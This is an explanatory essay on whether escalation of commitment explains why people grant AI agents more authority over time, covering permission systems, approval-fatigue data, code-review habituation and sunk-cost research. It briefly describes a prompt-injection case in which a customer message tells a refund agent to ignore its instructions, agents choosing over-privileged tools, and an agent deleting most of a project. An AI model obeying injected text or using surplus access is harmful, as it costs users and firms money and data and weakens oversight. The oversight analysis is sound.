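# Escalating commitment and the growing authority of AI agents

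## Escalation of commitment and the authority an AI agent holds

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue or invest more in a course of action despite evidence that it is going badly. Researchers in psychology and management have studied it since Barry Staw's 1976 experiment on investment decisions, and they have found it in bank lending, staff appraisals and professional basketball. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. People and firms often give an agent more access once it has done well and they have put work into it, and they seldom take any back. This superficially resembles escalation, because the commitment grows and nobody reconsiders it. If it is escalation in the researchers' sense, some of the remedies project managers use for escalation might work on access too.

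### How a failing project keeps its funding

In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) describe escalation as continuing with a losing course of action after getting bad news about it. The person has already chosen that course in pursuit of a goal and put money, time or effort into it, but could still withdraw.

Suppose a company has spent $2 million on new warehouse software that, in trials, handles orders more slowly than the old system. Finishing it will cost another $1 million, while a supplier offers a faster system for $800,000. The managers finish their own anyway because they feel they have put too much into it to stop. The $2 million is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. Since it is gone whichever option they choose, the managers should compare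 only $1 million for a slow system with $800,000 for a fast one. De-escalation would mean reducing the commitment, ending it or changing its course, for instance by keeping the parts of the software that work and buying the rest.

Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, reserve the term for cases where objective evidence shows that continuing is unwise, since putting more into a failing investment is often the best thing to do. The same managers would have been right to pay for the remaining work if it had cost $100,000 and cured the delay. Applying the term therefore requires judging the evidence, which is easy in a story with round numbers but much harder in a real office. Kelly and Milkman also count labour and emotional energy as investment, so a team that has spent months writing instructions for an agent and correcting its mistakes has invested in it, even if the invoices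 are small.

### How an agent gets access

A bad answer from a chatbot without tools has no effect until somebody acts on it, but tools can let a model act directly. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model combined with instructions and tools. Some tools fetch information, such as by searching a customer database. Others take actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. An agent can also use another agent as a tool.

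Most tools need a credential, such as an API key, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it has permission to use that service. According to *Restricted API keys*, from the payments company Stripe, whoever holds an account's secret key can do anything in that account, from reading customer data to triggering payouts. A restricted key can do only what its owner selects for each resource. The owner can also tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent, which adds extra controls, according to Stripe's *API keys*. By default, a person must approve every refund attempted with such a key. Administrators can delete that rule or change it, according to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, for example to require approval only above a certain amount or only when requests come in faster than a set rate.

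Each of these decisions is a grant, which lets an agent take a kind of action or reach a resource. A standing grant stays in force until someone removes it. An agent's authority is everything it can do with the grants and credentials it holds at a given time. An instruction to keep refunds small does not reduce that authority. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions affect what the agent tries to do but not what the software allows.

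Claude Code also shows how small a grant of authority can be. When the agent tries to run a project's tests and the user has chosen to review its actions, a prompt offers four answers. The user can approve this one command, approve it and stop being asked about commands of that form, approve it and switch to a setting called auto mode, or refuse. The second answer, one line below the first, saves a rule that applies to every future session in that project. Approval of file edits, by contrast, lapses when the session ends. To remove a saved rule, the user has to open a separate list of permissions or edit the file that stores them.

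In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic built it because developers who had to approve every file change and command couldn't start a long task and walk away, and some had chosen to bypass the checks altogether. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, most sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code now start in auto mode unless a user or administrator has chosen another. A new user's agent may therefore start with wide freedom to act that the user never considered. Another mode skips both the approval prompts and the classifier, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated environments where the agent can do no damage.

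From here on, "auto-approve" means to let an agent act without asking a person first, whether through a saved rule for one command, auto mode, or the mode with no checks. Auto-approving does not necessarily change what the agent can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates access from approval for its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox limits what the agent can technically access, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. A user can turn off the approval requests and keep the sandbox, which leaves the agent's access unchanged but removes a person's chance to refuse an action beforehand.

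That person may not have been refusing many requests. People who approve similar requests all day tend to read the later ones less closely. This habituation makes auto-approval look like a small loss.

Researchers have given far less attention to how an agent's permissions end. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that retain memory and other state between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. Those works offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them when circumstances change or let them expire over time. An agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and the system usually does not detect this.

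A firm can set a withdrawal condition, which is a measurable event, fixed in advance, that reduces or ends an agent's grant of authority. It can also hold an access review, a scheduled check in which someone keeps, narrows or removes each grant. With these safeguards, a standing grant need not be a mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easily reversed, and would let an agent qualify through its reputation, among other things. It also requires continuous checks and automatic revocation.

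### Why the list of grants understates authority

An agent can usually do more than its list of permissions shows. In a post to a computer security mailing list, Karp (2026) distinguishes permission from authority with an example. A program has permission to call a service, and the service updates a database whenever anyone calls it. The program therefore has the authority to update the database, although nobody gave it permission to do so directly.

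Coding agents often have more authority than their users realize. If a Claude Code user restricts the agent's web tool to a single site but also allows shell commands (text commands to the operating system), the agent can still reach any address on the internet through ordinary download programs, even though the user may feel that the network is closed. Similarly, a rule that approves a tool for running other commands also approves whatever follows it on the line, including a command to delete files.

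Permissions can also combine across several steps. An agent may read a document, rewrite it, and pass it to another system, which starts a process there. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that each permission in such a chain may look harmless while the whole chain creates a risk, which a reviewer who checks permissions one at a time will miss. It also describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. A list of what that agent may read would not include the data.

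Credentials widen the gap further. Security engineers have long held that every user or program should get only the access its job requires, a principle called least privilege, but practice falls far short of it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that accounts in one vendor's analysis of cloud systems used 1% of the permissions they held, and that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed. The first figure probably should not carry much weight alone because it comes from a single company, but the second is consistent with it.

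Access exceeds what a task needs partly because tailoring permissions takes labour. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of granting access one task at a time back to 1975, and argues that firms settled for access by role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. A support clerk, for example, has the same access all day, whatever the task. Convenience probably adds to the excess. When a Stripe customer makes a new restricted key by copying an old one, the new key starts with the old key's permissions, and somebody has to remember to remove the ones it doesn't need.

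Human staff leave much of this surplus unused, which is one reason it persists. Agents may be more likely to use it. In tests across 544 scenarios, reported in the same collection of measurements, 6 of 11 agents passed over an adequate tool for one with more privilege in over 30% of cases.

### A support agent from January to September

All this can build up without anyone making a large decision, as the example of an invented retailer shows. In January, the retailer starts using an AI agent in customer support. The agent reads customers' messages and drafts replies, which staff check and send. Its sponsor is the person or team that argued for it and is responsible for its results.

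| Month | What the agent may do | The question someone asks |
|---|---|---|
| January | Draft replies to customers | Are the drafts good enough to be useful? |
| March | Issue refunds of up to $50, each with a person's approval | Is $50 a small enough amount to try? |
| June | Issue the same refunds without approval | Do we still need to check each one? |
| September | No change yet; the sponsor asks for a $500 limit | Has the agent earned a higher limit? |

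By September the agent issues 3,000 refunds a month, and an audit of 1,500 of them has found no errors. The sponsor's request looks modest, and on a payment platform with rules like Stripe's, it might require changing only one number.

Until June, a person checked every refund and had some chance of noticing a bad week. The June decision removed that check and kept the $50 limit, but the limit applies to each refund, and nobody set one for the month. At 3,000 refunds a month, the agent can pay out as much as $150,000, and twice that if the number of refunds doubles. No one at the retailer considered whether to approve a monthly total of $150,000, because they were deciding only whether to keep checking refunds of up to $50. At the limit the sponsor now wants, the same number of refunds could total $1.5 million a month.

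The June change also combined two permissions that had been harmless separately: reading whatever customers write, which the agent has done since January, and issuing small refunds without a person's approval. OpenAI's guide to building agents gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. In January, a message like that could at worst have spoiled a draft. In March, a person would still have had to approve the refund. Since June, a better-disguised message asking for $45 can get the agent to pay it without anyone checking.

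This pattern is called creeping authority, in which authority grows through many small grants and nobody decides on the total. Computer scientists have long worried about something similar. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro describe systems in which users add authority bit by bit, facing a stream of irritating security prompts as they trade away their safety "piecemeal for functionality". Each of the retailer's grants was reasonable on its own terms, and a manager reviewing the minutes would have trouble finding one to object to.

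### The missing bad news

The retailer's situation fits much of the definition of escalation. It made a choice in January, has spent months of work on it, and in September can go further, stay put or pull back. But the audit was clean, so the retailer has not had bad news.

Researchers count reinvestment as escalation only when it follows bad results. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes the standard experiment, in which participants play a chief executive and put money into one of two projects. They learn whether it has done well or badly, then divide a second sum between the two projects. Most people would call reinvesting after good results sensible, and it is also more common. When Dhanda and colleagues reran Staw's experiment, participants gave their earlier choice more money after good results than after bad.

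Advice to people who build agents also assumes that agents will get more access as they succeed. OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". A sponsor who asks for a higher limit after 1,500 refunds without an error can fairly claim to be following that advice. Classic escalation starts from failure, whereas an agent's access usually widens after success. Research on escalation may therefore explain less of the growth in agents' authority than the resemblance suggests, unless some of the pressures it describes also affect people who have seen only good results.

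## How much more users let agents do as they gain experience

Most measurements of how people supervise agents over time come from software developers, who took up agents early and whose tools record what they approve. These measurements fairly consistently show that people who have used agents longer check fewer of the agents' actions one by one. It is much less clear whether this is because individual users relax or because cautious users stop using agents, and whether anyone gave an agent access it should not have had.

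### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The largest body of data is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analyzes millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. At the time, auto mode did not exist, and Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user had told it not to. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

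More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users are still overseeing the agent, and requiring them to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

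That may well be right, but the interruptions are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because many have little to do with catching mistakes. When Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the largest group (32%) supplied missing context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. As Anthropic points out, experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more input.

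Turns also vary in length. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a single prompt led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. These figures can't be combined directly with the interruption rates, because skill at a task is different from time spent with an agent. But if new users' turns averaged 5 actions and experienced users' averaged 12, new users who interrupted 5% of turns would interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users who interrupted 9% would interrupt once per 133. Experienced users could therefore interrupt more turns but a smaller share of the agent's actions.

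Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is some of the better evidence that giving an agent more autonomy was justified, because it covers both the agent's results and how much people supervised it. However, it comes from people who work for the company that makes the agent, and the models improved over those months.

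Anthropic infers from this and from the length of the longest turns that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted under 25 minutes in early autumn and over 45 minutes by January. Their length didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that the older models could already have worked for longer. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, but warns that METR's tests involve no real consequences and measure something different. A 50% success rate is a reasonable threshold for comparing models, but it is too low for users to stop checking a model's work.

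Larger tasks reduce checking even if users' attitudes don't change. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Tasks are also getting larger. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which examined use of OpenAI's Codex in the first half of 2026, reports a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who handed over at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. In any given week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point, and someone running that many can't read every request closely.

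### The same users or different ones

The rise from 20% to over 40% compares users at different stages and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their behavior. Anthropic published the curve on February 18, 2026, using data from people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. So the curve starts with nearly everyone who tried the product and ends with only its heaviest users.

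Suppose 100 people sign up. Twenty are enthusiasts who auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the first day, and the other 80 auto-approve 15%. The average among new users is 20%. If all 80 stop using the agent before their 750th session, the average among users who reach that session is 40%, even though no one has become more trusting.

This explanation requires lasting differences between people, and these do seem to exist. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. Most of the variation was due to neither, so a developer's general attitude falls far short of fully explaining how much autonomy they give agents.

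Anthropic describes the rise as gradual and attributes it to growing trust, but adds that some users may simply have been setting up the product the way they liked it. Probably both happen. Other explanations, including escalation of commitment, would fit the same curve. No one can now repeat the measurement under the same conditions, because auto mode has become the usual default.

### Requests that people almost always accept

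Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which attributes this to habituation, or "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so refusals had apparently fallen by more than half. However, neither article specifies the period or the users covered by its figure. By August, people who disliked the prompts could also switch to auto mode, so the users still answering them may have been a different group.

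People can accept nearly every request and still read each one carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person accepts 97. Likewise, the invented retailer couldn't tell from approvals alone whether its staff read each refund they approved between March and June or just clicked through. Anthropic's best evidence of inattention from ordinary use is that the same product's users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them before starting work, so they evidently can say no. But a plan gives people far more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder, so some of the difference in rejection rates would exist even if users read both with equal care.

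Anthropic tested this more directly in a controlled coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late groups were different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click from the start. All the testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic published the result to support its case for replacing these prompts with an automated approver.

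Even with those reservations, the drop looks like habituation. Habituation doesn't explain most of the failure, though, because about 83% of the dangerous commands got through early in a session, before repetition had much time to dull anyone's attention.

Users' saved settings are the closest thing to a count of the permissions that stay in force. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some kind of shell command without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode with no checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Because saved rules persist, these numbers could climb even if users trusted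 the agent no more than before. Anthropic does not report how many users have ever removed a rule.

### What developers report about themselves

Usage data rarely show whether a person has changed, so one alternative is to ask. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The researchers suspect that the share who had become less careful is actually higher, since people are unlikely to overstate their own carelessness. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all alike: "So after that,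 I stopped caring."

The decline is uneven, by the respondents' own account. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator rights. Skimming routine requests and slowing down for dangerous ones is a sensible use of attention if people can tell them apart. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online forums, so a third of this group can't be taken to mean a third of all developers. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to read repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

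The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that people may not guard well against dangerous agent actions. Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, but it was still 21%. Among developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%). That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and what they approved.

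These answers also bear on Anthropic's claim that experienced users swap one kind of oversight for another. If they did, developers who give agents more autonomy might be expected to compensate with other oversight, but Wu and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to review requests less closely and used no more safeguards than other developers. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. The data are self-reported and come from a single point in time, and the sample excluded nearly two-thirds of submissions, mostly because people had answered too fast. The findings also concern how much autonomy developers grant, which is only loosely related to how long they have used agents.

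Users need to notice that something is wrong to step in at the right moment, and experience with agents may not help much with that. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that the provided tests didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. Those with more programming skill did better, but those with more agent experience did not. After missing a defect, participants usually still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

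The same experiment offers weak evidence that a single success by an agent can undo the caution people feel after seeing it fail. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The numbers are very small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after an adjustment for difficulty.

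### Following the same reviewers

One study does track the same people over time, although they were reviewing finished code rather than approving an agent's actions. On GitHub, a person or an agent proposes a change to a project as a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or leave comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025 by 400 reviewers who had each handled at least 10 pull requests from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half.

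To measure scrutiny, they counted the comments that reviewers attached to particular lines of code, and the words in them. The change looks steeper when they rank all the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and compare the first tenth with the last:

| Per review | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines | 1.01 | 0.79 |
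| Words in those comments | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Reviewers therefore wrote 22% fewer comments and 28% fewer words. The most prolific reviewers may count for more in the last tenth, so comparing each person's first and second halves is a safer way to measure how much approval rose. That comparison also hides a lot of variation, since 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

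For each reviewer, Yu and colleagues then compared the change in approval rate with the change in comments per review. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to have larger drops in comments (the rank correlation was -0.556, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship). General leniency doesn't explain the result, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Size doesn't explain it either, since the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller.

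Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code was usually good, and rationally trusted it more. They may have had too much to review, so pull requests waited longer (the median wait grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5) and were eventually approved. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. The researchers favour habituation, probably under a growing workload, because reviewers who had simply come to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it as thoroughly as before.

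That argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but they are only partly that. Comments on code are often objections, so reviewers who find fewer problems comment less. If the agents' code improved during 2025, approvals would rise and comments would fall even among people who still read every line, and the two changes would be strongly correlated. The agents did receive updates that year, and the study has no measure of code quality, a gap it describes as crucial. It shows that many of the same people approved more and commented less, but not that they were wrong to do so.

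### When unchecked actions do damage

Whether people gave agents too much access depends partly on the harm that resulted, and the evidence of harm is mostly complaints. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. Problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had auto-approved the actions, and in 31 the approval prompt told the user too little to make an informed choice.

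Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts push users into always allowing the agent's actions. A user who keeps the prompts may have to answer hundreds in a session, and each shows a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever the script contains. In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. That permission covered much more than the duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

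Failures in the software around the model, such as filters that missed a dangerous command, contributed to more reports (218) than users did. Errors by the model itself contributed to 168. The 80 cases of auto-approval can't show that auto-approving makes damage more likely, because people post about lost files and not about sessions where nothing went wrong. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with no checks at all, so auto-approval would appear in many reports even if it made no difference. A fair test would compare how often damage occurs with and without auto-approval on similar tasks.

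Dropping some of these checks surely did no harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions of agents built on its models were irreversible, and a developer who stops reading requests to open files in a test folder takes on very little risk. Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to catch, because people can run code and review it before they release it. Even so, among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, 40% involved a permanent loss. The retailer has less room for error than most developers, since it can't test a refund before paying it and may never get the money back.

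## Whether escalation of commitment explains the widening

Usage data show that people tend to let agents do more over time, but not why. Escalation of commitment would be part of the reason if people gave an agent more access than its results justified because they had chosen it and put work into it. Experiments can separate the effect of commitment from the effect of the agent's results better than usage data can, because the researcher decides who makes the first choice and how it turns out.

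### Staw's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

In 1976, Barry Staw gave 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois the role of an executive handling a struggling company's money, with $10 million to invest in either its consumer division or its industrial one. Some participants chose the division themselves, while others read that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered while the other kept declining, or the chosen division had kept declining while the other recovered. Each participant then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured commitment by how much went to the division that had received the first investment.

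Participants gave that division more if they had chosen it themselves, and more after bad results than after good ones. They gave it the most when they had chosen it and it had done badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people put more into a failing choice because stopping would mean admitting they had chosen wrongly. However, the combination of responsibility and failure accounted for only about 2% of the variation in allocations, after allowing for the separate effects of responsibility and results.

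Later researchers have had trouble reproducing that combination. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's materials into Polish and analyzed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants invested similar amounts whether or not they had made the first choice, and invested more after good results than after bad. Those who had chosen a failing division showed no extra commitment to it. Skill with numbers and reflective thinking, which might have protected people from escalating, made no detectable difference either.

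Staw asked the responsible participants to justify their first choice briefly. Białek and colleagues left this step out of their replication, partly because explaining a choice also helps people remember the information behind it. The omission might matter, because if self-justification drives escalation, having to defend the choice could trigger it. They also did not check that participants understood the task. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation for the results, since only 40 participants split the money equally and excluding them barely changed the results.

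Dhanda and colleagues kept closer to Staw's procedure, in English, with 400 American participants recruited online. On average, they gave the division that had received the first investment these amounts out of $20 million:

| | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| After good results | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| After bad results | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

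Even people who had chosen a failing division gave it less than half of the new money. As in Staw's experiment, people gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, but the increase was $2.5 million after good results and $1.4 million after bad ones. The difference between those increases could be due to chance, so this experiment does not support the idea that failure makes people defend their own choices more strongly.

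People responsible for a choice may give it more money because they already preferred that option, rather than because they need to justify choosing it. Someone who picked the consumer division presumably thought it was the better investment, whereas someone who inherited that choice may have preferred the other division from the start.

Other results are also mixed. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only people whose own first choice had failed and observed no escalation. In an experiment with 257 undergraduates, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but it could occur without them. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to replicate Staw's study, lists Białek's attempt as failed and one from 2022 as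 mixed.

Escalation may still happen in firms. A manager who has championed an agent in front of colleagues has more to defend than a participant in an experiment dividing imaginary money, and Staw's effect may be stronger when a career depends on the outcome. But the 1976 result is too shaky to treat as an established fact about how people respond to failure, or to explain agents' access by itself.

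### Waste, losses and the wish to finish

People may also persist because they don't want to waste what they have spent. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine they had bought a $100 ticket for one ski trip and a $50 ticket for another, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips then turned out to be on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip.

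In another question, students imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90% complete, a competitor started selling a plane that was faster and much cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the funds anyway. In a version where the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested using $1 million to develop such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed.

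The spending seemed to affect people's forecasts too. In two other groups, students put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average if the company had already spent the money and 34% if it hadn't. A sponsor who has spent months on an agent could therefore sincerely overestimate its prospects.

Arkes and Blumer also tested the effect with real money. They sold season tickets to a university theater at the full price of $15 or at a randomly assigned discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the early difference only just passed a lenient statistical test, so this is weaker evidence than the answers to the plane question.

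One explanation for such behavior comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. In this theory, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss equals the square root of the dollars lost, and driving to a game through a blizzard feels as bad as losing $16. The drive then causes 4 units of pain, so if the game gives 4 units of pleasure, a fan with a free ticket doesn't care whether they go.

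A fan who paid $9 for the ticket feels 3 units of pain if they stay at home. If they go, the ticket and the blizzard together feel like losing $25, which is 5 units of pain, but enjoying the game leaves them only 1 unit down. They go because the blizzard adds less pain on top of an existing loss than it would by itself. Abandoning a project also turns a possible loss into a certain one, which people particularly dislike.

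The plane was nearly finished, though, and some of the students may have just wanted to finish it. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) lists this wish to complete a project among the effects that researchers have often confused with the sunk-cost effect. An agent's access has no natural end point, so nearness to completion probably matters less in decisions to widen it, unless a firm has set a target such as handling every refund automatically.

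### What the pooled studies found

Two meta-analyses support the sunk cost effect more strongly than the replications support Staw's experiment. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, compared the proposed causes of escalation across more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an online essay, takes these results as a sign that several behaviors share one name. Some people are protecting their image, some have interests that differ from their employer's, and some lack information about the alternatives. Only some of this behavior is a bias that greater awareness could correct.

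Roth and colleagues looked only at money already spent, but they separated two decisions that earlier researchers had often mixed. One is whether to use something already paid for, such as a theater ticket, and the other is whether to put more money into an unfinished project, such as the plane. Across about 100 measured effects, people with higher sunk costs leaned toward the option they had paid for by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The average was 0.58 standard deviations for using something and 0.44 for investing more, a difference that could be due to chance.

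People felt less pressure to use something they had paid for as time passed, but when they were deciding whether to invest more, the sunk-cost effect was larger if the first investment was long ago. Familiarity with economic decision-making, such as a business education, did not reliably protect people in either case.

The studies behind these averages disagree a great deal. A large field experiment in Zambia found no sign that households used more of a water purifier when they had paid more for it, and most players of a computer treasure hunt ignored what they had spent on reaching an island. Most of the studies used imaginary scenarios, and many used students. In the studies of further investment, only three samples were of non-students familiar with economic decisions, the people most like the managers who decide what an agent may do.

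### Four premises about agents

Escalation of commitment can explain why an agent's access widens only if someone has already invested in the agent, they have since had bad news about it, the person deciding on access is responsible for that investment, and widening access amounts to investing more.

There is usually an investment, as there is at the invented retailer, but much of it is staff effort rather than money, and effort may not have the same effect. According to Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), researchers still dispute whether mental effort creates a sunk-cost effect, because a series of direct replications failed to find one. The research would apply better to a large annual contract than to many hours of correcting drafts.

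Escalation of commitment is a response to bad news, which is mostly missing here, as it is from the retailer's clean audit. Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment offers weak evidence that people become more careful when they see an agent fail, whereas escalation would predict the opposite. A failure that nobody sees can't cause escalation either. A retailer that pays fraudulent refunds without noticing has a detection problem, and it will keep trusting the agent because it has seen nothing wrong.

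Responsibility varies more, since a sponsor has an earlier choice to defend, while an employee whose company picked the tool may not. The evidence that responsibility matters is also mixed. Dhanda and colleagues found an effect of responsibility when they repeated Staw's experiment, but not in a separate test in which 568 people imagined deciding whether to stick with a bet that a bus would arrive soon. Białek and colleagues found no effect of responsibility.

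When responsibility does have an effect, it may work partly by biasing how people evaluate new information. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people who were responsible for starting a project evaluated later information in a way that favored reinvesting, and this bias partly explained why they invested more. The retailer's sponsor may likewise see a clean audit as proof that the agent is ready for $500 refunds, while a finance manager sees only that it handled small ones. This is one argument for having someone other than the sponsor decide whether to expand the agent's authority.

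It is less clear whether wider access counts as further investment. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 costs nothing on the day, so in that respect it resembles getting more use out of something already paid for. But it also exposes the retailer to larger losses, which is more like putting in new money. If wider access is a kind of use, the research predicts that pressure from sunk costs should be strongest soon after payment and then fade. A request in the ninth month would fit that prediction badly unless regular bills kept reminding the retailer what the agent costs.

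Two findings could still apply to a firm that, like the retailer, has had only good results. People may favor their own choice even when it is succeeding, as participants in Dhanda and colleagues' study did, and they may use something more because they paid for it. A sponsor might ask for somewhat more access than an outsider would grant on the same evidence, and a firm with an expensive agent might look for extra work to give it. Both effects would give the agent a little more access than it should have, but it could still have earned most of what it received.

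Loss framing doesn't seem to apply here. In prospect theory, people tend to take risks when they are behind and avoid them when they are ahead. The retailer is ahead, so by this theory it should turn down the higher limit. The conditions for escalation could appear after the agent's first serious loss, when the retailer would have bad news, an investment to defend and a sponsor who had vouched for the agent. Escalation research may therefore be more useful for predicting whether the retailer will take access back than for explaining how the agent got it.

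### When past investment is a good reason to continue

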